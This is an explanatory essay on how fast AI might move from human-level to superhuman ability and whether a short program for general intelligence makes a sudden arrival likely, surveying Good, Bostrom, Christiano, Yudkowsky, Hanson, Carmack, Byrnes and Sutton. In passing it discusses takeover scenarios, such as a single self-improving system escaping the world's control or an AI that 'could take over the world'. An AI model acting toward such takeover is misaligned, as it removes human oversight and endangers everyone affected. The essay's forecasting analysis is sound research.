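# How fast advanced AI will arrive, and what the simplicity of its software has to do with it

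## What do people mean by a fast or a slow AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is the calendar time that transition takes. Mathematicians were already discussing the idea in the 1950s. Forecasts now range from days to decades, and some people expect no takeoff at all. Much of the dispute depends on how short the program for intelligence is and how much computing power it needs, and nobody has settled either question.

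*Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA, points out that a takeoff lasting years would let developers find and fix faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrived, whereas in a takeoff lasting days they might get only one attempt. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a fast takeoff would also leave governments no time for the long deliberation and trial and error they rely on.

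### Models, compute and the two kinds of progress

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The AI systems forecasters have in mind are mostly models, which are large arrays of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training a model means adjusting those numbers over many examples until the outputs are good. Running it means using the finished numbers to produce outputs.

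Training a model is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once and can then copy the model like any other file and run many copies at the same time. One reason people expect so much to follow from AGI is that a company could start millions of copies far more cheaply than it could train millions of employees, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* observes.

Training and running an AI model both use compute, or computing power, which is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Hardware progress means more or better chips, and so more FLOP for the same money. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce the same ability with fewer FLOP. Forecasters often multiply the two together and call the result effective compute, so a laboratory with ten times the chips and software three times as efficient has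 thirty times the effective compute. The distinction matters for speed because new chips need factories, which take years to build, while a better algorithm can run immediately on existing chips.

### Good's argument

The classic argument for expecting a takeoff has three steps and comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
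2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines are better designers in their turn, and the process repeats. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

Parts of Good's argument predate 1965. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and a 1959 version of Good's argument. The 1965 version is the one people quote, partly for its proviso. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, reproduces the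 passage, including Good's closing forecast that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

That forecast failed, but it was about when the loop would start. The three steps describe what happens after that, and they don't specify how long each round of redesign takes or how much ability it adds. Ten rounds would take ten weeks at a week each, or twenty years at two years each. If every round gained less than the one before, the explosion could slow to a stop, which is why later writers turned the argument into growth equations.

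The loop could also start gradually. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical coding assistant that does 1 percent of the work of building the next AI. Later systems might do 2, 5 or 50 percent, and an AGI could by definition do all of it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which a system's further improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than people's.

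*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, uses an example to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to notice, and it would become strong only if Google's products did most of its employees' work.

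### Four questions in one phrase

Two people who disagree about whether AI takeoff will be "fast" may be arguing about different things. The term covers at least four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Takeoff speed, strictly speaking, is how long the takeoff lasts. The other terms cause problems mainly when people use them instead of giving a number of days or years.

A discontinuity is a jump well above what past progress would have led people to expect, and researchers usually measure its size in years of progress at the old rate. CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of surprise, and contrasts the sudden jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons with the steadier improvement of computer processors. Progress can be very rapid without any jump, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to separate rapid progress from discontinuity because people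 so often confuse them. Whether progress counts as discontinuous also depends on which trend one extends. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a 2020 catalogue of the competing usages, notes that anyone who projected the technological progress of the 1700s into the 1800s would have missed the industrial revolution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one project would pull ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself until the rest of the world could no longer control it, a scenario nicknamed "hard takeoff" or "foom". Hanson thought it unlikely that any one project, or even a small group of them, would outpace everyone else. People have called Hanson's view "slow" ever since, but he also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, which is fast by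 almost any standard. The speed of takeoff and whether one project pulls ahead are still related, since a short takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up with the leader.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level. For years people argued mostly about timelines, but *Not all short timelines are created equal*, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, suggests that timelines are no longer the main disagreement. Many people who worry little about AI now expect AGI within ten years, but they also expect a very slow takeoff, in which AGI takes a long time to change much.

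### Putting numbers on fast and slow

Bostrom measured takeoff by the time it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and did not exclude a slow one, a conclusion the reading guide does not accept. He thought a slow takeoff would be the safest. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that it would give humanity time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

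Both ends of this measurement are hard to find in practice. The researcher Tobias Baumann has objected that AI will probably pass people in some fields long before others, so there may be no particular day on which it reaches human level. A loose definition of AGI also makes the takeoff look longer, because the measurement starts earlier. Cotra points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a weaker form of AGI in mind.

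In *Takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog The Sideways View, Paul Christiano (2018) avoided both thresholds by defining takeoff in terms of world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if output doubles within one year without that earlier four-year doubling.

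The word "slow" is misleading here. In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years, growing about 19 percent a year, and then doubles again in a single year. In recent decades it has grown by roughly 3 percent a year, a pace at which doubling takes about 23 years. Much of Christiano's slow takeoff could fit inside Bostrom's moderate class. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, reasoning that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real thing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

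The test is attractive because statisticians already measure output, but output can lag behind the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. While the AI part is small, it can grow quickly for years with little effect on total output. Once it is large, total output rises rapidly. Christiano's test could then classify a takeoff as fast even though the technology had improved gradually all along.

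Other definitions are based more directly on what AI can do. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This definition doesn't require businesses to have adopted the AI, which they may not do until long after it can do the work.

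Cotra prefers to look at physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop. On the slow view, the feedback loop cannot start until machines have also automated the physical side of making AI, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

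Sceptics give a much lower number, and many expect AI to speed research up modestly or only keep it from slowing down. Their position fits neither "fast" nor "slow". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls it "no takeoff" and tentatively puts the dividing line at economic growth of 30 percent in a single year. World output might never double in one year, in which case Christiano's test could not be applied.

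### A gradual takeoff can be short, and can come first

A hypothetical example shows how the answers to these questions can differ. On a scale invented for this example, 1 is human-level ability and 100 is ability far beyond it.

| Date | Gradual curve | Abrupt curve |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| January 2031 | 1 | 0.12 |
| January 2032 | 3 | 0.15 |
| January 2033 | 12 | 0.20 |
| January 2034 | 100 | 0.25 |
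| June 2034 | above 100 | leaps to 100 in three days |

The gradual curve has no jump. Growth is somewhat faster each year, and someone who had noticed the acceleration could have projected it forward. The takeoff still lasts only three years, from January 2031 to January 2034, which Bostrom would call moderate. The abrupt curve rises by about a quarter each year until June 2034, when it jumps in three days by roughly 25 years of progress at its old rate. That takeoff is fast in Bostrom's sense and contains a very large discontinuity.

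The gradual curve passes human level more than three years before the abrupt one and reaches 100 a few months sooner. AI would therefore transform the world earlier under the gradual curve, even though calling a takeoff "slow" ordinarily suggests it would happen later.

Christiano's post makes the same point with a graph of two curves, which Yudkowsky (2021) thought was unfair. He objected that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach differs between the two worlds, because it depends on what one believes about how ability grows. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. Yudkowsky would draw the slow curve starting to climb shortly before the fast one peaks and reaching the top afterwards.

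If the gradual curve in the example is shifted three years later, it passes human level in January 2034, five months before the leap, and reaches 100 in January 2037, two and a half years after the leap. This changes the timeline, but the takeoff is exactly as long and smooth as before, so we can't tell from the shape of the curves alone which one arrives first.

Forecasters also disagree about whether early arrival tends to go with a slow takeoff or a fast one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. Cotra, by contrast, thinks that anyone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait before AI can do all of a scientist's intellectual work.

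## Is the program for general intelligence short?

Software simplicity is the claim that the program that produces general intelligence is short, not counting what it learns once it is running. The best-known estimate of its length comes from John Carmack, the lead programmer of Doom and Quake, who now runs the AGI company Keen Technologies. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AGI would probably take tens of thousands of lines of code rather than millions, few enough for one person to write. He also bet that fewer than six key insights were still missing, and that each would probably fit on the back of an envelope. Even so, he does not expect a fast takeoff.

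In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* the following year, Carmack compared this with ordinary software. The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines of code, more than anyone could type in the rest of their life. The source code of AI systems such as GPT-3, a language model, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is only thousands of lines long, although they also rely on large software libraries.

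Carmack's figure is an experienced programmer's judgement about a program that does not exist yet. He bases it on the observations that today's AI programs are short and that the human genome is small.

### How short is a language model?

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a complete language model in 200 lines of Python, without using any outside AI library. The program reads the training text, splits it into tokens, defines the network, calculates how each of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) affects the error, and changes each one slightly to reduce the error. Karpathy trained it on about 32,000 first names. After a minute on a laptop, it was producing plausible new ones, such as "karia" and "lenne".

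The same method works for much larger models. Simon Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) describes another of Karpathy's programs, llm.c, which can train the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from scratch. The table compares both with a commercial model, using Karpathy's description of what large developers do.

| | microgpt | llm.c | Large commercial model |
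|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 200 | about 4,000 | not public |
| Learned parameters | 4,192 | 124 million | hundreds of billions |
| Training data | 32,000 names | 10 billion tokens | trillions of tokens |
| Training run | a laptop for a minute | eight chips for 90 minutes | thousands of chips for months |

From the first column to the second, the code grows twentyfold and the number of parameters grows about 30,000-fold. Adding the remaining steps towards a working chatbot doesn't lengthen the code much either. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that Karpathy's nanochat does the whole job, including the web page, in around 8,000 lines and for about $100 of computing. The program relies on PyTorch, a large library that handles the calculus and runs it efficiently on AI chips. Whether to count such libraries is partly a matter of taste, since microgpt does the same mathematics without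 one, though extremely slowly.

A commercial training run needs much more engineering. Karpathy lists software to filter the data and remove duplicates, to spread the work over thousands of chips, to keep low-precision arithmetic from going wrong, to train the finished model to hold conversations, and to serve it to millions of users. Karpathy thinks none of this changes the core algorithm, but all of it matters for making the algorithm work at scale. The leading companies keep this code private, so outsiders can't tell how long it is.

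When people say that intelligence is or isn't simple, they may be referring to any of three quantities, which can differ greatly in a language model.

Code length is the size of the program that people write. At 40 characters a line, microgpt comes to about 8 kilobytes.

Learned content is the size of what the program acquires through training, which for a language model means its weights. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, 50 million times the size of microgpt's code.

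Even a short program can take a lot of work to discover. Karpathy spent a decade trying to strip language models to their essentials before he arrived at the 200 lines of microgpt, and he was only simplifying methods that other researchers had already discovered. Even a single setting can be hard to get right. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, takes up four characters in microgpt. In a large model, a bad choice of such settings can waste millions of dollars, so developers run many smaller experiments first.

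### What the genome can and cannot tell us

Carmack also points out that human intelligence grows from a set of instructions that is small by the standards of modern software, so we know a compact starting point can be enough.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. Carmack puts the part that concerns the brain at around 40 megabytes and adds that it is "not tightly coded". He did not explain how he reached that figure, and any such division is partly arbitrary because many genes act both in the brain and elsewhere in the body, so the whole genome is the safer upper limit.

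For comparison, the table gives these sizes in lines of code, at an assumed 40 characters per line and one byte per character. It uses 30,000 lines for Carmack's "few tens of thousands".

| | Size | Equivalent in lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Carmack's AGI program | 1.2 megabytes | 30,000 |
| Brain's share of the genome, by Carmack's figure | 40 megabytes | 1 million |
| Whole genome | 775 megabytes | 19 million |
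| Chrome browser | about 1 gigabyte | 20 to 30 million |
| Connections in a brain, at one bit each | 12.5 terabytes | more than 300 billion |

The last row uses the common upper estimate of 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Even at one bit per connection, a wiring diagram would be 16,000 times the size of the entire genome. The genome therefore cannot list each connection. It must encode general rules for growing and adjusting them, and chance and experience must determine the rest. I think this is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the 40 megabytes.

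Getting from there to tens of thousands of lines is harder. The whole genome is nearly as long as Chrome, which is Carmack's example of a program too big for one person. If we accept the 40 megabytes, the limit drops to a million lines, which is still about thirty times Carmack's estimate. Ordinary source code is also repetitive, so 40 megabytes of dense information could correspond to several million lines. Carmack reaches his lower estimate by judging that evolution's code is wasteful and that brains do many things an AI could skip. That may well be right, but the genome's size doesn't establish it.

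Treating a genome as a program is also problematic because a genome does nothing until a living cell reads it. Cells then divide, move and signal to one another for years, and chemistry produces much of the result. A genome resembles a compressed file, which can be small because elaborate machinery exists to unpack it.

In information theory, the length of the shortest description of something depends on the language used, but changing the language adds at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. A fully general translator from DNA into computer code would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo. The laws of chemistry are compact, so the genome and the translator together might still be fairly short, but running them would take far more computing power than a brain uses. A program fast enough to be useful could be longer, because it might have to spell out many things that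 an embryo gets from chemistry. But much of what an embryo's cells do is build living tissue and keep it alive, which software doesn't need to copy.

People also learn for decades after they are born. The genome contains no algebra or French, and a child learns both from a culture that took many generations to develop. This limits what a short program could do when first run, but the program could still be short. Carmack accepts this limit and expects early AGI to resemble a toddler with a learning disability, which engineers and teachers would then educate. The genome argument limits only the length of the code, not the amount of learned content. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error in living animals to arrive at the human brain.

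### A uniform cortex and a "simple(ish) core"

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, makes a related argument from the anatomy of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out with random connections. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. If that is correct, a program would need to describe one unit and how the units connect, and could then repeat the description.

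Byrnes thinks this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence, and points to how much people can do with one brain design. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with brains that evolved for life on the savannah, and a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover.

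This argument is weak because nobody knows how the cortex works, as Byrnes acknowledges. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what its six layers do, and the simulations based on them are still toy models. If the cortex repeats one unit, a description of that unit will serve for the others, but we still don't know how long that description is. The cortex also depends on deeper brain structures, including the thalamus and the basal ganglia, and a working program might need those too. For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, Byrnes falls back on the argument that the whole brain still has to fit in the genome, which gives the earlier limit of millions of lines.

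Byrnes does not believe language models contain this core. He thinks developers make up for the lack of it with huge amounts of computing power and engineering, and that some other kind of AI will eventually replace language models. He states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it in the essay. Whether he is right may not matter much for code length. If language models can become generally intelligent, Karpathy's 200 lines already contain most of the central algorithm. If they can't, Byrnes expects the algorithm that can to be fairly simple too.

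### The bitter lesson

The history of AI offers a different kind of support. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually work best, by a large margin. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants to a competition in the 1970s built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to entrants using statistical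 methods that did much more computation. Computer vision researchers later replaced most of their hand-designed features with neural networks that had very few built-in assumptions.

Sutton thinks the cause is the falling price of computation. Building human knowledge into a program helps right away, which makes it tempting, but the gains level off. Search and learning keep improving as computers get cheaper.

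Sutton argues that because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", designers should keep the code they write short and general, building in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. On this view, the code can be short because the learned content is large and the program can gather it without help. This is no reason to expect that intelligence will take little computation to run, since the winning methods were the ones that used the most.

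Sutton's examples also lean towards problems with clear answers. Chess games are won or lost, and a speech recogniser's output can be checked against a transcript. The right measure of success is less obvious for running a company or choosing a research topic. Sutton also doesn't think the right general method exists yet. Summarising his position for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel says that, on Sutton's view, language models cannot learn on the job, and that scaling won't fix this without a new architecture. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* adds a reason why learning on the job would matter. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent in it, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. If so, an agent would never finish learning, even if the program that updates its knowledge were short.

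### Hanson's case for content and many tools

Robin Hanson thinks people are mistaken to look for a core. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture a minor addition. He drew on the experience of Doug Lenat, who concluded from his early program Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat then built Cyc, a large store of knowledge, but Hanson conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast.

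In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson described intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. He expects intelligence to resemble living things and industrial economies, which improve through a great many small changes, although academics like to reduce their subjects to a few essentials. He doubted that researchers could reproduce everything an insect does even with enough computing power, because so much of an insect's ability lies in handling many small, messy problems reliably. Hanson's *Irreducible Detail* makes a similar point about ecologists, who have good general theories but cannot use them to predict most of the details of a particular forest. He thinks intelligence also contains a lot of detail that nobody can compress.

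Hanson was right that content matters, and a model with hundreds of billions of weights holds a vast amount of it. But a short training program extracted that content from text, much as Sutton would have recommended, so developers needed very little code and did not have to enter the content by hand. Intelligence may also depend on many separate tools, but a brain or a network could acquire thousands of specialised tools through one general learning rule.

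The training text is itself a large input. People wrote it, and it contains much of human culture, so a language model's short program starts with help that an isolated learner would not have. Byrnes argues that a brain-like learner would need less of this help, because children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would not. But linguists who believe that grammar is partly innate cite the same children, and the program would have to include any innate grammar.

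Byrnes also counts the small amount of evolution separating chimpanzees from people as evidence for a simple core. Hanson instead attributes human success over chimpanzees to culture. In his view, once language let people pass on what they had learned precisely enough, knowledge accumulated over generations, and no major change in the brain's design was needed. Both explanations could be true, since a small change to a learning algorithm might have made culture possible. Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view, so neuroscience could settle part of the disagreement.

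### A short program can be hard to find

Hanson's emphasis on content is compatible with most of what Carmack, Byrnes and Sutton claim about code length. Carmack and Hanson disagree more sharply about how hard the program will be to find, with Carmack expecting it to take a handful of insights and Hanson expecting thousands.

Hanson's favourite illustration is Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. In a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson points out that Engelbart understood the key ideas of modern computing long before almost anyone else and had a skilled team working on them, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive. Hanson argues that this is because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of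 builders and users. Those insights need not make a program long, since some of them only improve a number in an existing line of code.

Shortness by itself does little to make a program easy to find. A file of 1.2 megabytes, the size of Carmack's imagined program, has 9.6 million bits, and the number of possible files of that size has almost three million digits. Researchers do not search blindly, so the difficulty depends largely on how good their clues are. Byrnes accepts that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. His examples are wheels on suitcases and the mathematics of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied an elegant framework. Byrnes's view depends on this possibility, because otherwise someone should have discovered the core already. Unlike Hanson, Byrnes expects that very little further work will be needed once the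 core is producing impressive results.

One of the longer replies to Byrnes's essay questions that last step by going back to language models. The commenter says that much of what makes them work is also simple and would fit in a guide of about 30 pages, yet it took many years of research and development to bring them to their present level. I think this is the best evidence either side has, because it concerns a program that exists. It shows that a short program can still take a lot of work to find, though a different algorithm might not need as much refinement.

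Carmack's own project has not been quick either. When Sutton joined Keen in 2023, Carmack admitted that nobody had "line of sight on a solution" but felt that there was "not that much left to do", according to Thubron's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*. Two years later, Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes Carmack presenting a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick, built to study fundamental unsolved problems in learning.

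## Would a short program make a sudden arrival more likely?

Carmack and Byrnes both expect the program for general intelligence to be short. Carmack does not believe in fast takeoffs, while Byrnes expects AI of the right kind to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within two years. So inferring a sudden arrival from a short program requires several more assumptions, and most of the argument since 2008 has been about those.

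### Five links

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The program for general intelligence is short.
2. Researchers already have most of it and lack only a few insights.
3. AI without those insights is much weaker than AI with them, so the last one brings a large gain.
4. Enough hardware to use the finished program already exists.
5. Whoever finds the last insight gets far ahead before others can copy it.

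If the first four links all hold, the arrival would be sudden. If the fifth also holds, only one project would have the result. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each assumes that all the links above it hold.

| Link | Probability, given the links above | Probability of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| Short program | 80% | 80% |
| Few insights missing | 50% | 40% |
| AI much weaker without them | 50% | 20% |
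| Hardware already exists | 60% | 12% |
| Finder pulls ahead | 40% | 4.8% |

Each probability in the chain is at least 40 percent, but their product is only about 5 percent. Proof that the program is short would raise that product only to 6 percent.

A short program would still make a sudden arrival more likely. Suppose the chance that only a few insights are missing is 50 percent with a short program and 20 percent with a long one, and the other figures stay the same. The probability of a sudden arrival by this route (links 2 to 4) is then 15 percent with a short program and 6 percent (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6) with a long one. On these numbers, a short program makes a sudden arrival two and a half times as likely, but it remains improbable. Someone who gave links 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 90 percent each would get 73 percent for a short program.

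The chain also covers only one route. AI that automates its own research might take off quickly whether its code was short or long.

### Few large insights or many small ones

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company called UberTool. Tools often help to improve other tools, and UberTool plans to use a set of them to improve one another repeatedly, in private, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement do happen, but they usually run out quickly. Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

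Engelbart's computing group was the nearest real case Hanson knew of, since it was explicitly trying to build tools that would help it build better tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference even if the team could have travelled forward in time to see modern software, because they would still have lacked the thousands of small insights behind that software.

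Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains, and that such an innovation should have a similarly large impact. He considered even farming too low a standard.

Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design". The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more it varies between firms. Other factors, such as information leaks and shared standards, narrow the lead by helping the losers copy the winner. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread far less unequally than some earlier transitions, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

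Yudkowsky accepted the list and added what he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own next round of work. He thought that recursivity, together with early wins making later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would have more of this advantage than teams of people with good tools.

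The Engelbart story is a single case about tools for people. A better text editor didn't make the programmers who used it any smarter, so their thinking, the slowest part of the loop, never improved. Yudkowsky's point was that an AI that contributed its own ideas would change that part too. But the story shows that a team can have the right big ideas and still lack most of what makes those ideas productive.

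Hanson's list also complicates the link between short code and a runaway winner. If intelligence depends on a few insights, its design is lumpy and the leader should be far ahead, but those insights are also easy to leak. A departing employee can take a simple idea to a competitor, but not a thousand small refinements spread across a company's staff.

### What chimpanzees are supposed to show

The main evidence for the third link, that a small addition can bring a huge gain, comes from biology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the argument: humans are vastly more successful in some ways than other hominids despite the small evolutionary distance between them, so the returns to intelligence may have jumped even if intelligence itself did not.

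Yudkowsky tried to make such arguments more exact in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report on how AI takeoff might unfold. The report treats intelligence as a process that turns investments into results, much as an economist might treat a factory. He later described his method as using a historical observation to work out a lower bound on the results that a given investment can produce.

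In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responds to Christiano's 2018 post on takeoff and explains what he thinks the chimpanzee case proves. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but they can also design nuclear power plants. Since so many abilities arrived together, he concludes that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must produce them together. AI researchers could come across a similar small step that yields a large gain.

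Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution was not optimising for what we care about. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at science because evolution never selected them for it. When a process optimises one thing, everything else can change in sudden jumps, as often happens with features of technology that nobody is trying to improve. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should climb more steadily. If general ability helps, designers will accept a somewhat slower or more expensive system to get a weak form of it early.

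Yudkowsky called that last idea very plausible. But he objected that the rest of the reply gives a reason AI might differ from evolution, then assumes the difference makes progress smooth. Christiano did not say what curve evolution had followed, or how that curve would change once people were doing the optimising.

Later writers narrowed the disagreement. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thinks there very probably were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, since humans did evolve. The commenter's remaining question is whether AI developers would overlook such changes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, ends up only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff. It also notes that Christiano's continuous takeoff is already much faster than any mainstream view.

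*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the human leap to culture, as Hanson does, and adds that culture let people use the learning of all earlier generations, an enormous resource that had been going to waste. AI developers also train each new model from scratch, but they discard relatively little by doing so, because each leading model uses far more compute than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest, and recovering all of that would hardly change the pace of progress.

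The same essay argues that the abilities of ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains grew. The gap between living chimpanzees and living humans looks abrupt partly because the species in between, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct. The comparison shows that a modest change in brain design can have enormous effects, but it provides little evidence about how likely such a leap is when thousands of engineers are measuring how useful their systems are at every step.

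### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano's general argument for a gradual takeoff is that a worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing, and that a slightly worse AGI would have nearly as large an effect on the world. Economic growth would therefore pass through 30 percent a year on its way from 3 percent to 3,000 percent.

The argument also has a commercial version. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would transform the world without taking it over, and made enormous profits in those six months.

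Yudkowsky mostly attacked the second premise, citing cases in which a forerunner had most of the ingredients but almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aircraft, but none was a working aircraft that flew 80 percent slower. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Go program AlphaGo added little to existing methods and still broke the trend in playing strength. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the ability, let alone 95 percent of the impact.

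In his own forecast, the world economy keeps growing at about 5 percent a year until the end, because regulation and slow adoption prevent weaker AI from noticeably raising output. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes months. Part of the disagreement is therefore about Christiano's choice of world output as the measure, since it can lag behind the technology.

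They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano wrote that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of nuclear fission, where a tiny change in the design can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others. If 1,000 neutrons each lead on average to 0.999 in the next generation, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if they each lead to 1.001, there are about 22 million.

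The arithmetic is right, but it omits how long each generation takes. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. In a reactor that can be very quick, since a generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI research took a week, the same factor would give one doubling in about 13 years. Crossing such a threshold produces a sudden takeoff only if the factor soon rises well above 1 or the generations are very short.

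In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to whether something so valuable could still be undiscovered. Christiano said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, and that the more people have searched a field, the more confident one can be of this. He called it an extremely strong regularity in large industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. Yudkowsky paraphrased this as the view that a real secret can survive only if the industry is tiny and the invention has almost no direct value.

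This is a good argument against the second link, and it has become stronger as the industry has grown, but it depends on the searchers looking in enough different places. Yudkowsky also offered a counterexample from inside the industry, AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It shocked researchers in its field by combining many pieces whose precedents were scattered around AI research. He thought this happened because only DeepMind knew how to combine them. If he is right, one laboratory can pull ahead by combining many modest ideas, without any great secret, and the fifth link can hold without the second.

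Some gradualists agree that simplicity would make a jump more likely but deny that intelligence is simple. *agi continues default trends* accepts that aircraft improved abruptly, because flight, like nuclear weapons, depends on insights into fairly simple physics. It suggests that intelligence is more like an economy, in which many parts interact and a breakthrough in one improves the whole only a little. That may describe a working mind well, but a short learning program could still produce the parts, just as it could produce Hanson's many tools.

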